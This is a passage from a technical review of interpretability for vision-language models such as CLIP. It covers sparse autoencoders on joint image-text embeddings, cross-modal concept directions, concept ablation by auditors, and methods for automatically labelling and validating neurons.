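Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, adapted the score to pairs of one image and one text. A latent that fires for only one modality scores zero. The outside encoder must now handle both modalities, so it has to be another model with a joint space. Matching images and texts are often not very similar in such a space. In CLIP, Pach and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.283 between photographs and the names of their classes, compared with 0.185 for random pairings.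 Scores across modalities are therefore likely to fall in a much narrower range than scores for images alone.

### Rewarding latents that serve both modalities

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, reached a very different picture from that of Papadimitriou and colleagues. They start from an assumption about energy, which they define as a latent's average squared activation. If a concept is truly shared, its latent should have the same energy in images as in texts:

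$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_i^2]$$

Equal energy doesn't guarantee a shared concept. A latent that fired for photographs of dogs and for captions about pianos could satisfy the equation too. The penalty that the researchers add to the autoencoder's loss is stricter, because it compares matching pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b}\cos\big(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{u}_n),\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{v}_n)\big)$$

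Here $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{u}_n)$ is the vector of latent activations for image $n$, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{v}_n)$ is the vector for its caption, and $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The loss falls when an image and its caption activate the same latents.

On CLIP, the penalty had almost no effect when its strength $\beta$ was below $10^{-4}$. Above $10^{-3}$, the autoencoder learned latents that were active on every input. These latents lower the penalty by making all the lists of activations more alike, but they carry no information. Dhimoïla and colleagues settled on a $\beta$ of about $10^{-4}$.

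The experiments also included an autoencoder based on the Matching Pursuit algorithm. A BatchTopK autoencoder scores all latents at once, whereas Matching Pursuit picks the latent whose direction best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. In these experiments it chose 20 latents per input.

To check that the penalty doesn't create false shared latents, the researchers built artificial embeddings from known features. In one set, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities. The average similarity between the activation patterns of learned latents and true features was 0.29 without the penalty and 0.52 with it. In the other set, the image and text directions differed, so each modality should have had its own latents. Both autoencoders recovered these about equally well, with similarities of 0.83 and 0.81.

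Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a million image and caption embeddings from each of six models. They counted a latent as bimodal if its modality score, computed from energy, lay between 0.05 and 0.95. With the penalty, the vast majority of latents were bimodal and had moderate energy, while a few unimodal latents had very high energy.

To find out which latents align images with captions, the study divided the total bridge score of all pairs that include a bimodal latent by the total for the remaining pairs. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal latents account for most of the alignment. The study also deleted the unimodal latents and measured how often the model could still match an image with its caption, or a caption with its image, among 256 candidates.

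| Model | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with penalty | Correct matches, all latents | Correct matches, bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 88.2% | 76.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 30.7% | 31.3% |

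The penalty made reconstruction only slightly worse. The largest drop among the six models was for CLIP ViT-B/32, where the share of variance explained fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. The ratio rose 13-fold for that model, but only 1.6- to 3.9-fold for the others. In four of the six models, it was already above 1 without the penalty. The ratio also tends to rise when more latents count as bimodal, since one bimodal latent is enough to put a pair in the numerator.

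Deleting the unimodal latents is a more direct test. In five of the six models, it barely affected matching on data like the autoencoder's training data. On COCO, the average loss was larger, at 5.2 percentage points. These losses are measured against the autoencoder's reconstructions, which already perform worse than the original embeddings. CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies ImageNet pictures with 60% accuracy from its original embeddings, but only 35% from the reconstructions.

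The deletion also removed most of the modality gap. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04. A measure that compares the whole distributions fell by only about half, from 0.68 to 0.36, so the distributions still differed.

The strongest unimodal latents were near-copies of one another. Those for text had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two ever fired together, and nearly every caption activated one. As a group, they supply an almost constant vector that marks the input as text, and a similar group does the same for images. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that Matching Pursuit may be prone to such duplicates. An auditor who counted latents would count the same text feature many times.

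The penalty made the dictionary less reproducible on CLIP, where the average distance between dictionaries from different random starts rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

### The same concept in two directions

A shared latent has only one direction, so it works best if images and texts represent the concept along the same one. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then correlated each image latent's activations with each text latent's across matching image-caption pairs from COCO. A high correlation suggests that the two latents stand for the same concept. An image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42).

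Lee and colleagues call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They found it in CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, in base-sized and large models. Latents with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even at correlations above 0.8, the distances between directions did not cluster near zero.

Latents that correlate across modalities don't always represent the same concept. Photographs of baseball games come with captions about bats, pitchers and stadiums, so matching by correlation could pair an image latent for the game with a text latent for stadiums. Some of the distance between them would then reflect a real difference in concept.

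The paper also proves that if the average similarity between matching images and texts is below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave things out, so the gap between real embeddings does not by itself show that the directions differ, and the measured distances are better evidence.

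### What a shared latent costs

If a concept's directions in images and in texts differ, the reconstruction loss is lower with a separate latent for each modality than with one shared latent. Let $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ be the image and text directions, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. Suppose the concept appears alone, at strength 1, and the autoencoder can use one latent per input. With one latent along $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ and another along $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, it reconstructs both inputs with zero loss.

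With a single latent along a unit vector $\mathbf{w}$, the autoencoder reconstructs $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ as $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi})\,\mathbf{w}$, which leaves a squared error of $1-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi})^2$. The same goes for $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, so the total is

$$2-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi})^2-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\psi})^2$$

The best $\mathbf{w}$ lies halfway between the two directions. Both squared terms then equal $(1+\rho)/2$, and the total loss is $1-\rho$. This is above zero unless the directions coincide, so an autoencoder with spare latents reduces its loss by splitting the concept.

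An autoencoder with too few latents has to represent several directions with the same latent. Lee and colleagues prove that it then groups the directions that a single vector can represent best, which are mostly those at small angles to one another. These directions need not belong to the same concept. The text direction for baseball might share a latent with the text direction for softball rather than with the image direction for baseball.

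An alignment penalty changes the calculation. Lee and colleagues analyse a simplified form of the penalty that Dhimoïla and colleagues use. It rewards the product of a latent's activations on the image and on the text, with weight $\lambda$. Separate latents earn no reward, because neither fires for both, so their loss stays at zero. A shared latent has an activation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ on each, which gives a loss of

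$$(1-\rho)-\lambda\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The shared latent wins once this is negative:

$$\lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

For the baseball pair, $\rho$ is 0.58 and the threshold is $0.84/1.58$, or about 0.53. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the shared latent has a loss of 0.025, and the autoencoder keeps two latents. At $\lambda = 0.6$ the loss is −0.054, and the two merge. The merged latent misses $(1-\rho)/2$, or 21%, of the squared length of the concept's direction in each modality.

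Kaushik and colleagues propose a penalty that adds $\sqrt{f_i(\mathbf{u})^2+f_i(\mathbf{v})^2}$ to the loss for each latent. For a concept at strength 1 in both an image and its caption, the penalty is 2 if the concept uses two latents, but 1.41 if it uses one at full strength. By Lee and colleagues' analysis, this penalty would merge the baseball latents at a weight of about 0.57. Above a weight of about 1.26, the loss is lower when the concept is left out, so neither modality activates a latent for it.

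Kaushik and colleagues prove that a split dictionary for well-aligned pairs can always be replaced by one in which every matching image and text share a latent. The new dictionary reconstructs the embeddings just as well, with at most one more active latent per input. But the proof adds a new latent for every pair in the data, so a million captioned images would require a million extra latents. It therefore doesn't show that the trade-off between alignment and reconstruction disappears when the dictionary's size is fixed.

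Lee and colleagues keep separate autoencoders for images and texts instead of merging them. After training, they match the latents one to one, choosing the matching with the highest total correlation. This renumbers the text latents but doesn't change their directions. They compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/32. For retrieval, they ranked COCO images and captions by the similarity of their latent activations instead of their original embeddings. Retrieval results are given as Recall@1, the share of queries for which the right answer ranked first.

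| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

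Matching afterwards more than doubled the best image-to-text result of the other methods without increasing reconstruction error, but its advantage depends on the setting. With 64 active latents per input instead of 32, the group-sparse penalty scored 11.8% from image to text, slightly higher than matching at 11.2%. On OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, matching scored 27.4% and the equal-energy penalty 27.1%. The group-sparse penalty had the highest ImageNet accuracy in every setting except with 16 active latents, where it scored 20.3% and matching scored 22.9%.

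All of these methods lose a lot of what CLIP can do. The same CLIP model reaches about 60% on ImageNet with its original embeddings. An auditor who reads only the matched latents therefore sees much less of how the model relates images to text.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies by Papadimitriou, Dhimoïla and Lee and their colleagues overlap in the models they examine, so differences between models can't explain much of the disagreement, but differences in their measures explain some of it. Papadimitriou and colleagues compute the modality score from average activations, and Dhimoïla and colleagues from squared ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues also define bimodal generously, so that it includes a latent with a score just under 0.95, which has almost 19 times as much energy in images as in texts.

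Both groups find that the strongest latents, the ones used most, are unimodal. They differ more over the many weaker latents, where the type and size of the autoencoder matter. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder on CLIP ViT-B/32, using the ratio of alignment through bimodal latents to alignment through unimodal ones.

| Autoencoder | 8 times the embedding's width, 20 active latents | 64 times the width, 50 active latents |
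|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| Matching Pursuit with penalty | 4.23 | 2.69 |

In the larger setting, a plain BatchTopK autoencoder did as well as the one with the penalty. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used BatchTopK, so their result may partly reflect the size of their dictionaries or their use of COCO. Lee and colleagues added the equal-energy penalty to a TopK autoencoder, so the penalty's poor results there are weak evidence about how it works with Matching Pursuit.

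The strength of the penalty is harder to reconcile. In Lee and colleagues' simplified model, a weight of $10^{-4}$ would merge only directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9999, yet Dhimoïla and colleagues used about that weight and found mostly bimodal latents. The two weights are on different scales, since Dhimoïla and colleagues normalise the activations first. A very small penalty can also have a large effect if split and shared dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well.

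There is a simple way for this to happen, which the analysis with one latent per input rules out. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be the unit vector halfway between the two baseball directions, and $\mathbf{r}$ the unit vector along their difference. Then

$$\boldsymbol{\phi} = 0.89\,\mathbf{m} + 0.46\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\psi} = 0.89\,\mathbf{m} - 0.46\,\mathbf{r}$$

An autoencoder with several active latents can represent baseball with a bimodal latent along $\mathbf{m}$ plus a unimodal latent along $\mathbf{r}$ or $-\mathbf{r}$. If $\mathbf{r}$ points the same way for every concept, all concepts can share one image latent and one text latent for this second part. This would resemble the dictionary Dhimoïla and colleagues describe, with bimodal latents for content and a few strong unimodal latents for the gap. If each concept has its own $\mathbf{r}$, the unimodal part would take as many latents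 as the split saves, and separate image and text latents for each concept are the better description.

A researcher could test this by computing $\mathbf{r}$ for many matched pairs and checking whether the vectors are similar. A constant offset alone probably doesn't explain the distances Lee and colleagues measured, because their autoencoders have bias terms that can absorb it. Until someone runs such a test, the number of unimodal latents in a dictionary is better evidence about the autoencoder than about CLIP, because two dictionaries that explain 85.9% and 83.7% of the variance in the same embeddings can lead to opposite conclusions.

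### Removing a concept from one modality only

The difference matters most to an auditor when they ablate a concept. Suppose the auditor wants to remove baseball from the joint space, as a stand-in for a more dangerous concept. They search with captions, find the text latent and set it to zero. In a split dictionary, that latent never fires on photographs, so zeroing it has no effect on them.

The table shows how much of the concept's energy remains if the auditor subtracts the removed part from the original embedding. It uses the cosine of 0.58 and assumes that the concept appears alone.

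| What the auditor removes | Left in captions | Left in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The text latent's activation | 0% | 100% |
| The text direction, from every embedding | 0% | 66% |
| One merged latent, halfway between | 21% | 21% |
| The text latent and the image latent | 0% | 0% |

The second row follows from the cosine. The text direction accounts for $0.58^2$, or 34%, of the image direction's squared length, so deleting it leaves 66%. A linear probe trained on photographs could still detect baseball easily.

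Searching for photographs using the caption "a baseball game" could mislead the auditor into thinking the ablation worked. The search gets worse because the caption's embedding has lost the concept, but the photographs' embeddings are unchanged, so a search that starts from another photograph of a game would still find them.

The 21% in the third row could mean two things. If the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ is the same for every concept, it encodes only whether the input is an image or a text, and nothing about baseball is left. If each concept has its own remainder, a probe could still recover baseball from it. An auditor can tell which is true by training separate probes on images and texts after the ablation.

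An intervention on the image side has the opposite limitation. Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA and gave LLaVA a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. When they pushed the "knife" latent to negative values, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives but still described the strawberries and the board. They suggest using this method to filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. The filter would not apply to the word "knife" in a user's prompt, because the prompt's text does not pass through the image encoder.

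Matched latents let an auditor find a concept in text and then act on it in images. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues chose the text latent that best separated captions mentioning the object from those that didn't. They then added the direction of the matching image latent to the embeddings of photographs without the object. The altered embeddings retrieved pictures of the object more reliably than the same edit did with either penalty. Matching the latents requires captioned images, and the method can fail for a concept too rare to have a stable latent in both modalities.

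## Naming visual features with words from the shared space

An auditor who has found a neuron, an attention head or a latent still has to work out what it responds to, and a large model has thousands of them. CLIP can score how well any phrase fits any picture, so an auditor can use it to automate most of this work. This may be the strongest practical argument for shared representations. CLIP can even supply words for the neurons of a classifier trained only on images, which has no shared space of its own.

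### From a neuron to a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label a neuron in three steps:

1. Take a set of unlabelled images and a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words. Embed both with CLIP and compute the similarity of every image to every word.
2. Run the same images through the model under study and record how strongly the neuron fires on each.
3. Choose the word whose similarities best match the neuron's activations.

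The choice of matching rule makes a large difference. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images on which the neuron barely fires. A better rule takes the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most, and asks how much more probable the word $t$ is for them than for images in general:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x) - \lambda\log p(t)$$

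Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $B$ contains two photographs of dogs. For each photograph, CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. Over all images, "animal" averages 0.3 and "dog" 0.05. The scores are −0.18 for "animal" and 1.16 for "dog", so the label is "dog". Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a version that lets an image belong partly to $B$.

The method labelled every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. The labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

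The last layer of a classifier allows a stricter test, because each neuron there stands for a known class. Oikarinen and Weng labelled 267 such neurons in a scene classifier, using a word list that included all the correct names. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name for 58% of them. Network Dissection, an older method that needs images in which people have labelled every pixel, did so for 44%.

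### From an attention head to several descriptions

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) labels parts of CLIP's image encoder. The encoder, a vision transformer, sums what each layer adds to the class token and projects the result linearly into the joint space. Leaving aside a normalisation step, each attention head's direct contribution is therefore a vector in the joint space, and an auditor can compare it with the embedding of any sentence.

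The researchers first checked which layers matter. Replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward layers in ViT-L/14 with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. The researchers then labelled the 64 heads in those four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Generate a large pool of image descriptions with ChatGPT and embed them.
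2. Record the head's contribution for many images.
3. Pick the description along which these contributions vary most from image to image.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next pick adds something new. Then return to step 3.

For one head, the top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Another had "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen", and a third had single letters of the alphabet.

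The labels also helped repair the model. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a model can rely on the background instead of the bird. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads associated with the background, accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group of pictures rose from 48% to 73%.

A short name such as "shapes" can leave out much of what a head encodes. Bu and Gandelsman point out that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head encodes several. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers, some of which use forms of attention that make the sum harder to write out.

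### From an image to a weighted list of words

An auditor may also want to know what a single embedding contains. SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrites an image embedding as a sum of word embeddings. It works like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of words, so nobody has to name the directions afterwards. The vocabulary holds 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. With these as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{C}$, the method finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimise

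$$\lVert \mathbf{C}\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1, \qquad \mathbf{w}\ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the image embedding. The penalty is set so that 5 to 20 words remain. Negative weights are ruled out because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

This assumes that CLIP represents a combination roughly as the sum of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one canvas and approximating its embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The best sum weighted the pictures almost equally, at 0.48 and 0.45. Its cosine similarity with the embedding of the combined picture was 0.76, so addition is a fair approximation but misses a good deal.

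The decompositions keep much of CLIP's ability to classify images, yet they often reconstruct the original embedding no better than a dictionary of random vectors. The researchers think the missing part is mostly noise. An auditor should be wary of that explanation, because a concept with no word on the list would also end up in the missing part.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) proposed a replacement called GRACE in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. SpLiCE solves a new problem for each image, whereas GRACE learns one mapping from a large dataset. It computes the image's similarity to every word, and a small network turns down the words that are irrelevant to the image. The results become weights $\mathbf{w}$ that sum to 1. The reconstruction is

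$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{Q}$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{C}$ are now the word embeddings and $\mathbf{Q}$ is a learned rotation that moves them closer to the images. Because of the modality gap, GRACE does not try to reproduce each embedding exactly. Training instead requires that each reconstruction be closest to its own original and that the similarities between images stay the same.

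The table compares results for CLIP ViT-B/32. Faithfulness measures how well a reconstruction preserves the original embedding's predictions. Retrieval is the share of Flickr30k photos for which the right caption ranks first. EXPLAIN-R is an earlier method that takes its concepts from a separate captioning model.

| Embedding | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet faithfulness | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
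| Original CLIP | 61.9% | – | 67.2% |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 36.4% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 45.7% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 48.5% |

GRACE's weights also match human judgements of how similar pairs of videos are more closely, with a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.52 for the original embeddings. They are easier to read as well. Classifiers that used them to identify the kind of activity in a video needed about 28 concepts instead of 633, though their average precision was 72.5% instead of 86.1%.

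Part of GRACE's advantage on ImageNet may come from the set-up, since GRACE trained on ImageNet with words from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used its general web vocabulary. GRACE's loss of accuracy also matters for an audit, because the words describe a model whose predictions differ noticeably from CLIP's. Some of the words are odd, too. The strongest concept for rickshaws is "tokyo", followed by "flower delivery", and "casio g" comes up for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. CLIP may associate rickshaws with Tokyo, or the word list may have lacked a better match.

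### An audit with SemanticLens

Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, a Berlin institute, combined labelling with a measure of what each neuron contributes to a prediction. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in August 2025. The January 2025 preprint, from which the following figures come, sets out three steps:

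1. For each neuron, collect about 30 images that activate it most and crop them to the part that makes it fire.
2. Embed the crops with a CLIP-type model and average the results. This gives the neuron a position $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k$ in the joint space.
3. Trace predictions backwards through the model to score how much each neuron contributed to them.

The auditor can then type a phrase and rank the model's neurons by their similarity to it. Dreyer and colleagues did this with ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier trained without text. A search for "person" found a neuron for hijabs and one for dark skin, and a search for "watermark" found neurons for writing laid over pictures.

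To audit a class, they wrote one list of concepts that ought to matter and another of concepts that ought not to. Each neuron's score for a list is its best match with any phrase $\mathbf{v}$ on it, minus its similarity to an empty prompt $\mathbf{v}_0$:

$$a_k = \max_{\mathbf{v}}\left[\,s(\mathbf{v},\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k)-s(\mathbf{v}_0,\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k)\,\right]$$

For the class "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle. The model used these, but it also relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because many ImageNet photographs of oxen show farmers at work in the tropics. In each of 26 other classes, the researchers found that the model also relied on neurons for irrelevant or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", children for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum".

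The researchers needed images as well as word labels to uncover the problem with oxen. Some important neurons matched nothing on the original list of concepts, and the researchers recognised the palm trees, Indian people and watermarks only when they looked at the images. Even then, the labels are not always clear. The preprint describes neuron 179 in one layer both as a detector of long-furred animals on grass and as the neuron for Indian people, so either the neuron is polysemantic or one of the numbers is a misprint.

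A second audit covered a VGG-16, an older type of image classifier, trained to tell melanoma from other skin conditions. The labels for its neurons came from WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. Some neurons matched signs dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil. Others responded to reddish skin, blue plasters and the rulers doctors place beside a lesion. The model treated red skin and plasters as strong evidence against melanoma.

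Dreyer and colleagues tried to correct this by deleting the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that they had labelled as spurious. Separately, they retrained the model without the affected images and pasted plasters, rulers and similar artefacts at random onto the rest. Both versions did slightly better on clean images. But when the researchers added a red tint to pictures without melanoma, the accuracy of the version with deleted neurons still fell by more than 20%, and only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the tint. Labelling had helped them find a real fault, but the labelled neurons accounted for only a small part of it.

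### Sentences in place of test images

A joint space also lets an auditor look for failures before collecting any photographs. A linear classifier that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input can take sentence embeddings too, so the auditor can write descriptions such as "a seagull in a forest", see which ones it misclassifies, and collect photographs only for those. Subtracting each modality's mean embedding first helps, because the modality gap shifts the scores. The auditor still needs the photographs to confirm a failure, because the classifier may get them right even when it misclassifies the description.

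A model such as ResNet50v2 takes only images as input, so the sentences have to be turned into pictures. Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures without oxen that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. One of these alone did not fool the classifier. A real photograph of an ox got a higher "ox" score than a generated picture more than 98% of the time. When all three were in the same picture, this figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the model's top five guesses more than half the time. An auditor who tested each cue separately would have missed this failure.

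Words can also help an auditor find suspicious patterns in an existing dataset. Bhalla and colleagues averaged SpLiCE's weights over whole classes of images. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. In ImageNet, SpLiCE associated monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures of monarchs showed purple flowers. A classifier trained on such data may do badly on men in swimwear or butterflies on bare ground, so an auditor can test it on those groups.

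### How accurate the labels are

Comparing automatic labels with human ones does not work well as a way to evaluate them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any labelling method on one set of human annotations. People had described the same neurons so differently that a vague word matched their descriptions better than more specific labels did.

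Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead test a neuron's label by generating pictures of the labelled concept and checking whether the neuron fires more on them than on ordinary photographs. Output neurons of a ResNet-18, whose classes are known, fired more on generated pictures of the right class than on ordinary photographs 98% of the time, compared with 47% for generated pictures of a random class. Labels for lower layers were generally less accurate than those for higher layers.

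Dreyer and colleagues adapted this test to compare labelling methods on ResNet50v2. A label scores 1 if the neuron responds more to pictures of the labelled concept than to pictures of any other concept on the list, and 0 if it responds least to them. The INVERT method uses labelled images and no CLIP model.

| Source of labels | First block of layers | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.51 | 0.09 |
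| INVERT | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| SemanticLens | 0.53 | 0.45 |

In the last block, labels from CLIP-type models are far better than chance but often not the best on the list. In the first block, they are hardly better than random labels, probably because the list contains few words that fit what early neurons detect.

All these scores are too high for labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, generated images of cats will activate it strongly, so the label "cat" passes CoSy's test even though it leaves out dogs. The older practice of showing people the images that activate a neuron most favors labels that are too broad, because "animal" describes all of those images too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked 18 measures for such errors. Only five passed, including the correlation between a concept's presence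 and the neuron's activation, and both measures used in CoSy failed.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger human study that used correlation over the whole range of activations. It tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, and the average correlations ran from 0.12 to 0.19. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.16, so its labels explain under 3% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity. Its labels were a good match for 65.5% of neurons in the earlier check because a label can fit the few images that activate a neuron most and still predict little about its response to other images.

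The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, raters with that error rate will find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 130 others. The neurons were also often polysemantic, and the researchers expect that some methods would do better on the latents of sparse autoencoders.

The best method in the study, Linear Explanations, uses SigLIP to fit a label to all of a neuron's activations. Two methods based on large language models did no better than older ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because those methods use only the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and because their quality varies from neuron to neuron.

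### Why labels go wrong

The modality gap is the easiest source of error to correct. It shifts all image-word similarities by roughly the same amount, so it hardly affects CLIP-Dissect, which compares words on the same image, or TextSpan, which uses only variation between images. It does affect SpLiCE, which builds an image embedding out of words. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract each modality's mean, and without this step their results were worse on every measure they tried.

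Subtracting the mean does not help if a concept has different directions in images and in text, as with the baseball latents that Lee and colleagues found. GRACE's rotation can improve the overall fit, but it applies to all the words at once, so it cannot correct one word without moving the others.

A vocabulary that lacks the right concept causes larger errors. Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar in meaning CLIP-Dissect's labels for the output neurons of a ResNet-50 were to the true class names. The similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names. SpLiCE had the same problem with animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which are hard to describe in one or two words. CLIP-Dissect always returns the closest word in its list, so the auditor gets no warning when none fits. SemanticLens can leave a neuron unlabelled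 if nothing fits well enough, which is how the palm trees were found.

The most serious problem for an audit is that the labelling model may share the blind spots of the model it labels. CLIP tends to confuse a thing with its written name. When SpLiCE was applied to a photograph containing a sign, it listed the words on the sign, so a neuron whose top images contain writing could easily get a label based on the written words. Hufe and colleagues added text to melanoma images and showed that WhyLesionCLIP, which supplied the labels for the melanoma audit, has the same weakness.

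The risk is greatest when researchers use CLIP to label its own neurons. If CLIP can't distinguish two skin conditions, its neurons will respond to both, and both will match the same word equally well, so the label will look correct. Generated test images aren't a fully independent check either, because some image generators also use CLIP's representations.

### Checking a label before relying on it

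One remedy is to report how uncertain a label is. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the labelling on many random resamples of the images. Each neuron then gets a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on how likely the set is to include the true one. The guarantee doesn't protect against a mistake that CLIP makes on every sample.

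Human review can catch such mistakes, and it has become much cheaper. Having people check one label against every image in a large test set would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues cut this to $0.72 by choosing 90 informative images per neuron and combining two raters' answers with a statistical model of their errors. They used SigLIP to choose the images and, in one version, to help interpret the answers. This could have favoured Linear Explanations, which also uses SigLIP, but that method still came first when only the human ratings counted.

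New labelling methods can also too closely resemble the test used to score them. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise labels over several rounds and, much like CoSy, generates images of candidate concepts during this process. A high CoSy score is therefore weaker evidence for such a method than for one that never used generated images.

The best way to check a label is to change the model and see whether the label predicts the result. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) argues for such interventions as the most provably faithful way to explain a model's behaviour. In a test on photographs of celebrities' faces, Bhalla and colleagues set SpLiCE's weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then used CLIP to judge whether each person wore glasses. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at identifying the person's gender fell only from 97%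 to 96%. Removing the words impaired the task they describe and barely affected the other, which is much better evidence for the labels than a set of matching pictures.

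## Shared weights and separate circuits

CLIP's image and text encoders share no weights, so it is not surprising that some concepts have different directions in the two modalities. Many newer models process images and text with the same weights, but this doesn't guarantee shared features, because a model can still use some neurons and attention heads for photographs and others for sentences. In the most careful comparison so far, the neurons and heads used for each were mostly different.

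### Three designs with similar names

People use "weight sharing" and "weight tying" for three different designs.

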